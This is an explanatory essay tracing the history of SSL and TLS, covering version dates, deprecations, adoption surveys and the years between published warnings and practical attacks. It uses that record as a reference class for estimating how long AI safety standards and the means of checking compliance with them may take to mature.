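# How long security protocols took to mature, and what that implies for the timing of AI safety standards

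## What are SSL and TLS, and what would count as a mature standard?

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts a connection between two computers and lets one confirm the other's identity. A protocol is a set of rules for which messages two machines exchange, in what order and in what format. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, released the first version in 1995 under the name Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the Internet, took over the work in the mid-1990s and has published every version since 1999 as TLS. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) calls TLS the de facto means of securing communication on the web.

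The history of TLS may interest people who write AI safety rules because its designers could not force anyone to adopt it, attackers and researchers have probed it for three decades, and the dates are public. But there are several defensible answers to how long it took to mature, and choosing among them requires some knowledge of how the protocol works and who maintains it.

### One purchase over TLS

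Suppose a customer in a café buys shoes from an online shop. The card number crosses the café's wireless network and then equipment belonging to companies that neither the customer nor the shop chose. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current specification, assumes an attacker with complete control of the network. Against that attacker, TLS should keep the card number secret, reveal any change to the data in transit, and let the customer's browser verify that it has reached the real shop.

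The work begins with the handshake, the opening exchange between the browser and the shop's server. In TLS 1.3 it runs roughly as follows.

1. The browser sends the TLS versions and cipher suites it supports, a random number, and its half of the material for a shared key.
2. The server replies with the version and cipher suite it has selected and its own half of the key material. Both computers can now calculate the same secret keys, while someone who has copied both messages cannot. Nearly everything after this point travels encrypted.
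3. The server sends its certificate, a file that ties the shop's web address to a public key, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. The browser checks that an organisation it trusts issued the certificate. Because of the signature, an impostor gains nothing by copying the certificate alone.
4. Each side sends a check value calculated over the whole handshake. If someone altered a message on the way, the values fail to match and the connection ends.

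The card number then goes out in encrypted pieces known as records.

A cipher suite is a named set of algorithms that the two sides may agree to use. Van der Merwe gives an example from TLS 1.2 that combines RSA (for the certificate and key exchange), AES (for encrypting the data) and SHA-256 (for detecting changes to it). Packt's textbook chapter *TLS version 1.3* counts 319 cipher suites across all versions up to TLS 1.2, many of them outdated and insecure, whereas the TLS 1.3 specification defines five.

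TLS does not by itself hide how much data the shoe buyer and the shop exchange. Its protection also stops at the shop's server, so no version of the protocol can protect card numbers that the shop stores carelessly.

### Shared versions and downgrade

The browser and the server can complete a handshake only if they use the same version of the protocol. The version determines the message format, how both sides calculate keys and which algorithms are available, and TLS 1.3 is not directly compatible with earlier versions. A shop whose server accepted only the newest version would turn away customers whose phones are too old to support it. Operators therefore tend to keep several versions running, and the handshake includes a negotiation to find one that both computers support. Negotiation also lets operators change algorithms without replacing the whole protocol, according to Packt's *Downgrade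 attacks*.

Negotiation also makes downgrade attacks possible. The two computers send their first messages before they share a key, so an attacker on the network can interfere with those messages to try to make both sides settle on an older or weaker option than the best one they both support. The check value at the end of the handshake should catch this, but it depends on the algorithms the two sides have just chosen, and if those are weak enough, an attacker may be able to forge it.

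The designers of TLS 1.3 added a further safeguard. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but agrees to an older version must place a fixed eight-byte pattern in its random number, and a TLS 1.3 browser that receives the pattern must end the connection. Rescorla acknowledges that this gives no protection when the older version uses static RSA, a key exchange method that TLS 1.3 dropped.

So an old version can endanger people whose software is up to date, for as long as their software and the servers they visit still accept it. Removing that danger requires switching off the old version as well as publishing a better one.

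### Who does what

The IETF writes the TLS specification and publishes it in numbered documents called RFCs, but no single organisation runs TLS. The IETF describes its standards as voluntary and says it has no power to control or even patrol the Internet. It has no formal membership, though more than 7,000 people take part in a typical year. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of voting.

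Programmers then turn the text into code. Most application developers rely on a shared library, such as OpenSSL, a free package that many servers use, instead of writing their own. Browser makers and server operators deploy the libraries and choose which TLS versions to leave on. Certificate authorities issue certificates to vouch that a key belongs to a given website, and some have vouched wrongly. In the TLS specification, Rescorla leaves it to the people who design and build software that runs on top of TLS to decide how a program should interpret the certificates it receives.

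An IETF decision therefore affects the shoe shop only after several other people have made decisions of their own. When the IETF told everyone to stop using TLS 1.0, nothing changed on a given server until its operator edited the settings or installed software whose developers had removed TLS 1.0.

### Flaws in the design and flaws in a program

Web encryption can fail because of a flaw in the design of SSL or TLS or a mistake in the software that implements it, though news reports tend to describe both as holes in SSL or TLS. A design flaw exposes everyone who follows the specification correctly. For example, TLS allowed two computers to run a new handshake inside an existing connection but did not securely tie the new handshake to that connection. Fixing this weakness, known as the renegotiation flaw of 2009, required a change to the protocol.

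A flaw in one program harms that program's users and the people who connect to them. Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a missing length check in OpenSSL. A corrected release of OpenSSL fixed it without a change to the TLS specification. Rescorla similarly warns that if a program's random-number generator is broken, an attacker may be able to predict the keys even if the protocol is sound.

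A standard can be mature while the software that implements it is not, so the date of maturity depends on which one is being judged. A mathematical proof about a protocol's design can rule out certain design flaws, but it doesn't show that the software is free of coding errors such as a missing length check.

Sometimes, though, program flaws become so common that a protocol's designers have to work around them. Under older versions of TLS, a server that received a version number higher than any it supported should have replied with its own highest version, but many servers rejected the connection instead. A browser could try again with a lower number, but retrying this way makes downgrades easier, and Rescorla recommends against it. For TLS 1.3, the IETF stopped waiting for operators to repair their servers. The browser now puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field and lists the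 versions it actually supports elsewhere in the message.

### Five dates for maturity

The IETF has its own maturity labels, but they may not be a reliable measure of maturity. A specification enters the standards track as a "Proposed Standard" and can later become an "Internet Standard". *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, describes an Internet Standard as stable and well understood, with several independent implementations that work together and substantial operational experience. TLS 1.3 seems to meet this description, but its specification was still labelled a Proposed Standard when the IETF reissued it in July 2026.

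This is normal. *Characterization of Proposed Standards* (Kolkman, Bradner and Turner, 2014) reports that few protocols progress through all the levels, and that most popular IETF protocols stay at Proposed Standard because the community often sees no need to upgrade them. Since the label only records whether someone completed the upgrade process, five other milestones are more informative about maturity.

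| Milestone | What fixes the date | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Specification published | The IETF issues the RFC (or, for early SSL, Netscape releases the specification) | The standards body |
| Design withstands analysis | Researchers have proved or machine-checked the main security properties, and no later attack has overturned the result | Researchers |
| Majority use | More than half of the connections or sites in a survey use the version | Browser makers and server operators |
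| Old version deprecated | The IETF formally instructs people to stop using the predecessor | The standards body |
| Old version nearly gone | Surveys find the predecessor on a few percent of systems or fewer | The slowest operators |

Different people control these dates, so there is no reason for the intervals between them to match. The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999 and deprecated it in 2021. TLS 1.0 was mature in 1999 if publication is the test, but it never matured if its design had to withstand analysis in the sense used here. The current specification classes its security as insufficient and forbids its use.

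Analysis can also come before publication. For earlier versions, van der Merwe describes a reactive process in which researchers announced attacks and the IETF responded with patches or put the fix in the next version. For TLS 1.3, the working group invited analysis before release. As a result, much of the evidence about the design already existed when the standard was published.

Whether a version has reached majority use depends on what a survey counts. A few very large sites carry a great deal of traffic, so a new version can protect most connections before most sites have adopted it. A server that offers TLS 1.3 to modern browsers may also still accept TLS 1.0 from any client that requests it, so support for the old version can continue long after the new one reaches majority use. The long tail is the small share of systems that keep an old version for years after most have moved to a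 newer one.

A superseded protocol version is easy to confuse with a deprecated one. TLS 1.2 is superseded and frozen, but the IETF has not deprecated it as it did TLS 1.0 and 1.1. The July 2026 reissue of TLS 1.3 formally "obsoletes" the document that defined TLS 1.2, but it also sets new requirements for programs that use TLS 1.2, so the older version is still permitted. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9851 on TLS 1.2 is in Feature Freeze* (2026) announced a separate IETF document, published the same month, that closes TLS 1.2 to new features.

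### Forecasting from past cases

Reference-class forecasting turns a record like this into an estimate by finding past cases that resemble the new one and starting from how long they took. It grew out of work that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. *Planning for the planning fallacy* explains the distinction behind the method. A planner who takes the inside view estimates from the details of the project at hand, while a planner who takes the outside view treats the project as one member of a class. The inside view tends to produce optimism, which is the "planning fallacy" of the title. In an example from LessWrong's *Outside view*, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline on average, but finished one day before it. Collins, in *The outside view*, advises forecasters to start with the figure for the class and adjust it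 cautiously for whatever is unusual about the new case.

The main weakness is choosing the reference class, since any new case resembles many old ones in some respect and the arithmetic can't settle which to use. TLS alone gives very different figures. If a new standard resembles SSL in 1995, a first attempt in a field whose tools for analysis were immature, the relevant interval might be the 23 years from that release to TLS 1.3. If it resembles TLS 1.3, which experienced people began drafting in spring 2014 and published in August 2018, the interval is a little over four years.

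One protocol is also a very small reference class. Collins cites research on private equity decisions by Lovallo and colleagues (2012), who found that an outside view performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. TLS alone is one such familiar analogy, so a forecast based on it needs to consider other security standards too.

### What the forecast would be about

An AI safety standard is a written, shared requirement for how developers build, test or manage an AI system to limit harm. One example is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025. Developers who sign up to the chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for severe risks before putting them on the European market.

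Verification infrastructure is the tests, auditors, records and technical tools that outsiders use to check that developers meet such a standard. One working example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from leading developers. Some of this checking is easy for TLS, because anyone can connect to the shoe shop's server and find out in seconds which versions it accepts. Outsiders cannot tell from talking to a chatbot whether its developer carried out a proper risk assessment, so a forecast for AI needs dates for both the written rules and the means of checking compliance.

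## How long did each stage take from SSL 2.0 to TLS 1.3?

Netscape released SSL 2.0 in February 1995 (it never released version 1.0), and the IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, 23 years and six months later. The publication dates below come from *Coming of Age* by Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018), a study of six years of TLS use. The deprecation dates are those of three IETF documents: Turner and Polk's *Prohibiting Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) Version 2.0* (2011), Barnes, Thomson and colleagues' *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (2015), and Moriarty and Farrell's *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2021).

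| Version | Published | Time since previous version | Deprecated | Publication to deprecation | Successor's publication to deprecation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | February 1995 | – | March 2011 | 16 years 1 month | 14 years 4 months |
| SSL 3.0 | November 1996 | 1 year 9 months | June 2015 | 18 years 7 months | 16 years 5 months |
| TLS 1.0 | January 1999 | 2 years 2 months | March 2021 | 22 years 2 months | 14 years 11 months |
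| TLS 1.1 | April 2006 | 7 years 3 months | March 2021 | 14 years 11 months | 12 years 7 months |
| TLS 1.2 | August 2008 | 2 years 4 months | Not yet | – | – |
| TLS 1.3 | August 2018 | 10 years | Current version | – | – |

The IETF deprecated SSL 2.0 about 16 years after its publication, SSL 3.0 after about 19 and TLS 1.0 after about 22. These figures include time before a replacement existed. The intervals are 12.5 to 16.5 years when counted from the publication of each version's successor. That is a fairly narrow range, but it rests on only three decisions, since the IETF deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 together.

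Drafts of these documents circulate online for years before publication, so the dates need some care. Barnes and colleagues, for example, date TLS 1.1 to 2002 and TLS 1.2 to 2006 in their introduction, though their reference list gives the correct dates of April 2006 and August 2008. The wrong years are roughly when drafting began. Using them would make the gap between TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 three years instead of seven.

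### The seven years between TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1

According to the IETF's record, Rescorla and Dierks's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.1* was published on 26 April 2006, 87 months after TLS 1.0. The last draft, which Dierks and Rescorla (2005) submitted the previous June, contains a dated list of changes that can be used to divide up those 87 months.

There is no sign of work on a new version for the first 37 months, until Rescorla's earliest entry in February 2002. Over the next 16 months, Rescorla corrected errors in the text and added defences against newly published attacks on CBC, a method of encrypting data in linked blocks. The draft became "TLS 1.1" only in November 2002, when Rescorla presented it to the working group. *Minutes of the TLS working group meeting* (Treese, 2002) lists four other technical subjects for the same one-hour session.

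Review took another 24 months, from June 2003 to June 2005. The list has no entries for 13 of those months, between June 2003 and July 2004. Publication took ten more months.

None of these documents gives a reason for the slow pace, but there seems to have been little urgency. Programmers could defend against the CBC weakness without a new version of the protocol. OpenSSL's change log describes a 2002 countermeasure in which the library sends an empty piece of data ahead of the real data. Dierks and Rescorla wrote that the new version contained "some small security improvements". The working group also had other work. Rescorla's slides for a 2006 meeting list, alongside TLS 1.1, newly published documents on protocol extensions, a variant of TLS for datagrams, elliptic-curve cipher suites and resuming earlier sessions.

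The first draft of TLS 1.2 is dated 18 February 2006, two months before TLS 1.1 came out (Dierks and Rescorla, 2006). The IETF published the final version 30 months after that draft. Drafting of TLS 1.3 began in spring 2014, five years and eight months after TLS 1.2 was published.

Drafting and review took four years and two months for TLS 1.1, two and a half years for TLS 1.2, and four years and four months for TLS 1.3. The wait before drafting began varied much more, from nothing to almost six years. The IETF was not drafting a successor for about eight years and nine months of the 19 and a half years between TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.3. Forecasters can therefore predict a standard's publication date a good deal more precisely once drafting has begun.

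### From publication to majority use

To find out what browsers and servers did with each version, Kotzias and colleagues combined two kinds of measurement. The first was a record of 319.3 billion connections from February 2012 to March 2018. Monitoring software at several universities and research networks, most of them in North America, collected it by reading the unencrypted opening messages of each handshake. These messages show which versions and cipher suites the client offered and which the server chose. (A client is the program that opens the connection, such as a browser or a phone app.)

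The second source was Censys, which scans the internet by trying to connect to every IPv4 address. Its scans from August 2015 to May 2018 covered about 46 million machines. The scanner can request outdated options, so it can find servers that still accept them even if no ordinary visitor requests them.

In early 2012 nearly all the recorded connections used TLS 1.0, then 13 years old. (The paper gives the share as 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another.) By February 2018 its share had fallen to 2.8%, and about 90% of connections used TLS 1.2. TLS 1.1's share grew somewhat from mid-2012 to late 2013, then shrank as TLS 1.2 replaced it, so TLS 1.1 seems to have become obsolete without ever reaching majority use.

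TLS 1.2 took six years from publication to account for more than half of all connections. For the first five, hardly anyone could use it in an ordinary browser. Chrome added support in August 2013, Safari and Internet Explorer followed that autumn, and Firefox did so in February 2014. TLS 1.2 reached majority use within roughly a year of Chrome adding it. Most of the six years therefore passed before browser makers added support, and users took comparatively little time to install the new browsers.

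Clients began offering TLS 1.3 before the standard was final. In April 2018, four months before publication, 23.6% of connections came from clients that offered some form of TLS 1.3, up from 0.5% in February. Few servers were ready, and only 1.3% of connections used it. Kotzias concluded in APNIC's *Coming of age* (2018), a summary of the study for a general audience, that the gap between standardising a technique and deploying it had shrunk from years to practically zero. This conclusion was fair for browsers but premature for servers.

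Software support doesn't guarantee use, either. Some cipher suites provide forward secrecy, which keeps recorded traffic safe even if someone later steals the server's private key. In 2012 more than 80% of clients offered these suites, but more than 60% of connections lacked forward secrecy because servers chose other suites. The large shift to forward secrecy started in June 2013, just as Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance appeared, and by 2018 more than 90% of connections had it. Kotzias and colleagues caution that the timing doesn't prove the disclosures caused the change.

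These figures cover only North American universities and research institutions. The paper acknowledges a possible geographical bias but describes the dataset as large enough to represent many features of real traffic. Students and researchers probably own newer devices than most internet users, so the worldwide share of old protocol versions may well have been higher.

### Five years for RC4, one month for Heartbleed

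RC4 is an encryption algorithm that many older cipher suites use. After researchers published an attack on CBC in 2011, security advisers encouraged server operators to switch to RC4. From March 2013, other researchers published a series of attacks on RC4. In August 2013, 60% of the connections that Kotzias and colleagues recorded used RC4. The IETF prohibited it in February 2015, and by March 2018 its share was almost zero.

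Servers moved away from RC4 before clients did. The share of connections using it started to fall almost 18 months before the number of clients offering it dropped sharply. The major browsers removed RC4 between May 2015 and September 2016. According to the paper, operators may have dismissed the first attack as impractical and acted decisively only after stronger attacks made the trend clear.

The outcome was very different for Heartbleed, the missing length check in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues, whose 2014 measurements the study cites, estimated that at least 23.7% of servers were vulnerable on the day of disclosure. Within a month, their scans found fewer than 2% still vulnerable.

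Several things probably explain the contrast. Heartbleed was severe, easy to exploit and widely reported. It was also a flaw in a program, so operators could install the corrected OpenSSL without blocking any visitors. An operator who stops accepting RC4 or an old TLS version blocks every visitor whose software supports nothing better. The Heartbleed figure therefore shows how fast operators can act when acting has little downside for them, and is a poor guide to how long a change of standard takes.

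Even this repair was incomplete. Four years later, in May 2018, 0.32% of the roughly 40 million servers in the Censys scans were still vulnerable. That is probably more than 100,000 machines whose operators had not installed a free fix for one of the best-known security flaws.

### The IETF deprecated versions after most people had left them

Kotzias and colleagues never observed a significant number of SSL 2.0 connections, or of SSL 3.0 connections after mid-2014, a year before its deprecation. Three years before the IETF deprecated TLS 1.0, its share of the connections they observed had fallen to 2.8%. Böck (2021), in *IETF formally deprecates TLS 1.0 and 1.1*, wrote that the decision "merely codifies what is already widespread practice", and browser makers had already moved to drop both versions.

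The TLS 1.1 specification warned in 2006 that programs would lose the ability to send SSL 2.0 opening messages "with all due haste". Turner and Polk turned that warning into a prohibition in 2011. One deficiency they listed was that SSL 2.0 does not protect its handshake messages, which leaves it open to downgrades. They still let servers accept an opening message in the old format, as long as the server did not then use SSL 2.0.

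The final step was quick for SSL 3.0. Researchers published POODLE, an attack on that version, in October 2014, and Barnes and colleagues published the prohibition on its use eight months later. They explained that nobody could repair SSL 3.0 because the repairs depended on extensions, which were only introduced with TLS 1.0.

The IETF deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in two steps. In 2015 it told programmers that they "should not" use these versions, and in 2021 Moriarty and Farrell changed the wording to "must not". They also had to amend 84 other RFCs that referred to the old versions, including standards for email and internet telephony. An old version can evidently become embedded in many other rules, which may be partly why formal deprecation takes so long.

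Moriarty and Farrell thought that the years since 2008 had given people enough time to move to TLS 1.2. They accepted that some systems might still be unable to use it, and that anyone who followed the new rule would lose contact with those systems.

Around the time of the 2021 document, Kopriva, who writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security-monitoring group, found that the share of public web servers accepting the old TLS versions had not fallen significantly in six months. In this record, a deprecation date is a rough guide to when the IETF reached agreement, but a poor estimate of when people stopped using a version, which happened earlier, or of when operators switched it off, which in many cases has still not happened.

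### Why a long tail remains

In September 2015, more than 45% of servers in the Censys scans still accepted SSL 3.0, three months after the IETF prohibited it and 16 years after its replacement appeared. In May 2018 the figure was just under 25%. But the protocol was rarely used. In February 2018 it accounted for about 360,000 connections in the passive record, less than 0.01% of the total. The record also contained 1,200 SSL 2.0 connections, all to servers at a single university.

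Some of the tail consists of abandoned software. Kotzias and colleagues identified programs by their "fingerprint", the set and order of options that a program lists in its opening message. Updating a program's TLS code usually changes its fingerprint. Yet 1,203 fingerprints remained in use for more than 1,200 days and accounted for 21.75% of the connections with usable data. The researchers inferred that a significant share of traffic came from software that nobody had updated since 2014.

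Many such programs run on devices whose makers never supply updates, including phones, printers and light bulbs. Android 2.3, for example, supports nothing newer than TLS 1.0. According to Google, it ran on 0.3% of the devices that connected to its app store. If that share held across the more than two billion Android devices, about six million phones and tablets would run it.

Browser makers and website operators both keep old options for compatibility. A browser maker who removes one may break some websites and lose users to a rival browser in which those sites still work. Website operators worry about losing visitors who have old browsers. In 2018, clients still offered 3DES, a slow algorithm from the 1970s, in 69% of connections as a last resort for outdated servers, but servers chose it in only 0.3% of connections.

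Inattention probably explains much of the tail. Some servers, including one belonging to one of Iran's largest banks, selected RC4 even when the client offered much stronger algorithms that the server also supported. SSL 3.0 may have survived on so many servers because modern browsers never request it. An operator who leaves it on sees no errors and gets no complaints, so nothing prompts a change until someone finds a way to exploit it.

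Large sites also continue to support old protocols. According to TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols*, the security company F5 found that the 100 most popular sites were more likely to accept SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 than servers with much less traffic. This may be because the largest sites have the most to lose from turning away old devices. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the incomplete adoption of TLS 1.3, attributing it mainly to operating systems that people still use but their makers no longer maintain.

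### Which versions are in use in 2026

The security researcher Scott Helme regularly crawls a list of the million most popular websites and counts how many sites negotiate each version of TLS. Helme (2026) reports the following numbers.

| Version | June 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 378,162 | 576,464 |
| TLS 1.2 | 180,121 | 70,395 |
| TLS 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TLS 1.0 | 512 | 106 |

Of the million sites on the list, 819,002 responded to the crawl on 13 June 2026, but the table records a version for only 646,965 of them. The remaining 172,000 or so presumably include many sites that did not offer an encrypted connection. Among the sites with a recorded version, 89% used TLS 1.3, 11% used TLS 1.2 and less than 0.02% used TLS 1.0. Among all responding sites, 70% used TLS 1.3.

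In June 2022, 68% of the sites with a recorded version used TLS 1.3. It had reached a majority of these sites less than four years after publication, whereas TLS 1.2 took six years to reach a majority of connections. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts sites and the second counts connections.

Helme describes the old versions as essentially gone, which is true for ordinary visitors to popular sites. The crawl records only the version each site negotiates with a modern crawler, so it doesn't show which older versions a server still accepts. Finding those requires a separate connection attempt with each version.

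The two methods gave very different results even when applied at about the same time. In early 2018, TLS 1.0 accounted for 2.8% of connections in the university data. That March, the certificate authority DigiCert (2018) cited a survey in which 88% of 150,000 encrypted websites still accepted TLS 1.0.

More recent scans show a smaller but still wide gap. *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found that around 22% of addresses accepted TLS 1.0 and 1.1, almost unchanged over the year. About 1.43% accepted SSL 3.0, and 0.25% accepted SSL 2.0.

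Kopriva's denominator is far broader than Helme's. It consists of the 124 to 166 million public addresses that responded on the port used for encrypted web traffic, including some home routers that serve only a settings page. Even 0.25% of them is at least 310,000 addresses still accepting SSL 2.0, almost 30 years after its release and 13 years after the IETF prohibited it. Only about 44% of the addresses accepted TLS 1.2, which suggests that many of the others did not complete a TLS connection at all. Among servers that do use TLS, the share accepting TLS 1.0 could therefore be closer to half than to 22%.

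| Date | Measurement | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Version used (Kotzias and colleagues) | Connections at mainly North American universities and research networks | TLS 1.0: 2.8% |
| March 2018 | Versions accepted (DigiCert) | 150,000 encrypted websites | TLS 1.0: 88% |
| May 2018 | Versions accepted (Kotzias and colleagues) | Servers found by scanning IPv4 addresses | SSL 3.0: just under 25% |
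| December 2024 | Versions accepted (Kopriva) | 124–166 million addresses | TLS 1.0: about 22%; SSL 3.0: about 1.43% |
| June 2026 | Version used (Helme) | 646,965 popular websites | TLS 1.0: under 0.02% |

When an old version counts as "nearly gone" therefore depends heavily on the measure. TLS 1.0 reached that point in use around the start of 2018, 19 years after publication and almost 12 years after TLS 1.1 replaced it, but had not reached it in acceptance by the end of 2024. Acceptance matters for security too, because of downgrade attacks.

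### The slow retirement of TLS 1.2

The IETF has now begun to retire TLS 1.2, as it did earlier versions, with three documents published in July 2026. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) announced the first, a reissue of the TLS 1.3 specification, on 11 July. The reissue keeps the same version number, so it adds no row to the chronology.

The second document, RFC 9851, freezes TLS 1.2. According to the RFC Editor's announcement, the only exceptions are urgent security fixes and new entries in two lists of labels that other protocols use when they run over TLS.

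RFC 9852, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026), requires new protocols that use TLS to make TLS 1.3 the default and allows TLS 1.2 only as an extra option. The rule does not apply to existing protocols. As recently as November 2022, the IETF's advice was that programs must support TLS 1.2 and should support TLS 1.3. Salz and Aviram justify the change by citing TLS 1.3's wide use and comprehensive security proofs, and they add that the working group is developing defences against future quantum computers only for TLS 1.3. They accept that a careful operator can still configure TLS 1.2 securely, though with much more effort.

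How's My SSL?, a service that rates the security of browsers and other clients, is moving away from TLS 1.2 faster than the IETF. It announced in *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) that it would mark TLS 1.2 connections as "Improvable" from June 2026 and "Bad" from 14 December 2026.

The IETF has not yet set a date for formally deprecating TLS 1.2. It deprecated earlier versions between 12 years 7 months and 16 years 5 months after their successors came out. If TLS 1.2 follows the same pattern, it will be deprecated between March 2031 and January 2035, when it will be 22 to 26 years old. The faster spread of TLS 1.3 is a reason to expect a date near the start of that range, or sooner.

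## Why did known weaknesses stay until someone attacked them?

The long tail explains why people kept using old versions of TLS, but not why new versions contained weaknesses that researchers had already described. The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999 with two flaws that researchers had pointed out in 1995 and 1996. TLS 1.2, published in 2008, still had three others that dated from 2002 or earlier.

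### Design, release, break, patch

Van der Merwe, in an account begun with the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson, calls the reactive process behind every version up to TLS 1.2 a "design-release-break-patch" cycle. Most analysis came after publication, so users of the standard were exposed until the working group issued an extension, interim advice or a new version.

Van der Merwe considers this way of working understandable for its time, because the mathematical tools for checking such a large protocol were immature. An early analysis of TLS in 2008 covered only key exchange in which neither side proves its identity, and another in 2010 left out the encryption of the handshake's final messages. The design itself also made proofs harder. Up to TLS 1.2, the two computers encrypted the end of the handshake with the same keys they then used for data, which violates a standard security goal for key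 exchange. Researchers did not publish a security model meant to handle this overlap until 2012.

Academics also had little reason to get involved early. They earned the most recognition for a striking attack on a finished standard, and the working group mostly engaged with them after publication. But two of the most influential attacks, BEAST and CRIME, came from hackers outside academia. Both required detailed knowledge of how browsers and websites use TLS, as well as of the cryptography.

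The remaining cause was a belief that nobody could exploit the known weaknesses in practice. Many early warnings described a flaw in theory, without a working attack. Van der Merwe describes a trickle of papers on TLS turning into a flood after researchers found the renegotiation flaw in 2009.

### Five weaknesses from warning to removal

In RSA key exchange, the browser chooses a secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. Daniel Bleichenbacher showed in 1998 that an attacker could work out the secret from the server's error messages, which revealed whether an encrypted secret was correctly formatted. The designers of TLS 1.0 added a two-paragraph note telling servers to continue with a random value instead of reporting the error. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, this removed the revealing message but opened a possible leak through the server's response time, which TLS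 1.2 addressed nine years later. A safer way to format the secret was available by then, but the designers of TLS 1.1 and 1.2 kept the old one for compatibility with earlier versions.

New variants of Bleichenbacher's attack kept appearing. DROWN, in 2016, used a server's leftover support for SSL 2.0 to attack connections that used newer versions. Two years later, about 3.5% of the roughly 150,000 sites in one survey still accepted SSL 2.0. Researchers announced ROBOT ("Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat") in 2017.

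TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key exchange in 2018. For TLS 1.2, the IETF advised against it in November 2022 and prohibited it on 16 July 2026 (RFC Editor, *RFC 10015 on Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2*, 2026). Aviram (2026), who was also first author of the DROWN paper, explains in *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* that variants of Bleichenbacher's attack "arise every few years" because programmers find the countermeasure hard to implement correctly. One vulnerable server also endangers every other server that shares its key, and RSA key exchange lacks forward secrecy.

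CBC encryption links each block to the one before it, so the first block needs a starting value. TLS 1.0 used the last encrypted block of the previous record, which anyone watching the network had already seen. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway had described the problem with predictable starting values in 1995. The IETF fixed it in TLS 1.1, in 2006.

Five years later, Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo presented BEAST, which exploited the predictable values to recover the cookies that keep users logged in to websites. The website *Cryptographic competitions* lists BEAST among cryptography's "disasters" and notes that almost all encrypted websites were still using TLS 1.0. The attack also depended on a separate, previously unknown flaw in the browser. Bryant (2011), in *Microsoft releases Security Advisory 2588513*, told customers that they were at "minimal risk" and that Microsoft had no reports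 of anyone using the attack. Browser makers responded by splitting data into records differently, which made TLS 1.0 safe against BEAST. By March 2013, Apple was the only major browser maker that had not done so.

**Padding errors.** CBC works on blocks of a fixed size, so the sender pads the last one and the receiver checks the padding. Serge Vaudenay warned in 2002 that a receiver's reaction to bad padding could reveal the contents of a message, and named SSL and TLS among the standards affected. For TLS 1.1, the working group told programmers to make the check take about the same time whether or not the padding was valid. The group knew a small timing difference remained but believed nobody could exploit it.

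The TLS 1.2 specification acknowledged that its defense against padding attacks on CBC encryption left a small timing channel, but said the channel was not believed to be large enough to exploit. In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson showed with their Lucky Thirteen attack that it could be exploited. The repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL. According to Salz and Aviram, the first attempt to write code that always takes the same time introduced an even more severe flaw. POODLE, the 2014 attack that led the IETF to prohibit SSL 3.0, also exploited padding but did not depend on timing. TLS 1.2 offered newer cipher suites that avoid the problem, and TLS 1.3 removed CBC altogether.

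When software compresses data before encrypting it, the length of the result can reveal something about the data. John Kelsey described this leak in theory in 2002, and Duong and Rizzo exploited it in 2012 with CRIME, an attack that recovered cookies. Operators and browser makers widely responded by switching off compression in TLS, and TLS 1.3 removed the feature. This did not protect websites that compressed their pages before passing them to TLS, which two attacks, TIME and BREACH, exploited in 2013. *Summarizing Known Attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram TLS (DTLS)* (Sheffer, Holz and Saint-Andre, 2015) reported no known defence against BREACH within TLS itself.

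Early versions of SSL and TLS included cipher suites with keys deliberately weakened to meet the US export rules of the 1990s. In 1996, David Wagner and Bruce Schneier warned that an attacker might get two computers to confuse messages from different cipher suites. Van der Merwe concludes that people forgot or ignored the warning. The IETF dropped the export suites from TLS 1.1, but many servers kept them. In 2015, researchers published FREAK, which exploited bugs in certain programs, and Logjam, which exploited a flaw in the protocol. Both attacks relied on servers that still supported the export suites.

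| Weakness | First warning | Practical attack | Warning to attack | First version without it | Warning to that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA key exchange | 1998 | 2016 (DROWN), 2017 (ROBOT) | 18 years | TLS 1.3 (2018) | 20 years |
| Predictable starting values | 1995 | 2011 (BEAST) | 16 years | TLS 1.1 (2006) | 11 years |
| Padding errors | 2002 | 2013 (Lucky Thirteen) | 11 years | TLS 1.3 (2018) | 16 years |
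| Compression | 2002 | 2012 (CRIME) | 10 years | TLS 1.3 (2018) | 16 years |
| Export-grade keys | 1996 | 2015 (FREAK, Logjam) | 19 years | TLS 1.1 (2006) | 10 years |

The median lag from warning to attack is 16 years, but it depends on which attacks count as practical. Sheffer and colleagues list Bleichenbacher's original work among the practical attacks on TLS, and counting it would cut the first lag to zero. Vaudenay and three colleagues published a paper in 2003 on intercepting a password sent over TLS, and counting that attack would cut the lag for padding errors to a year. With both changes, the median falls to 10 years.

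The table also leaves out any warnings that never led to an attack, so it can't show how likely a given warning is to lead to one.

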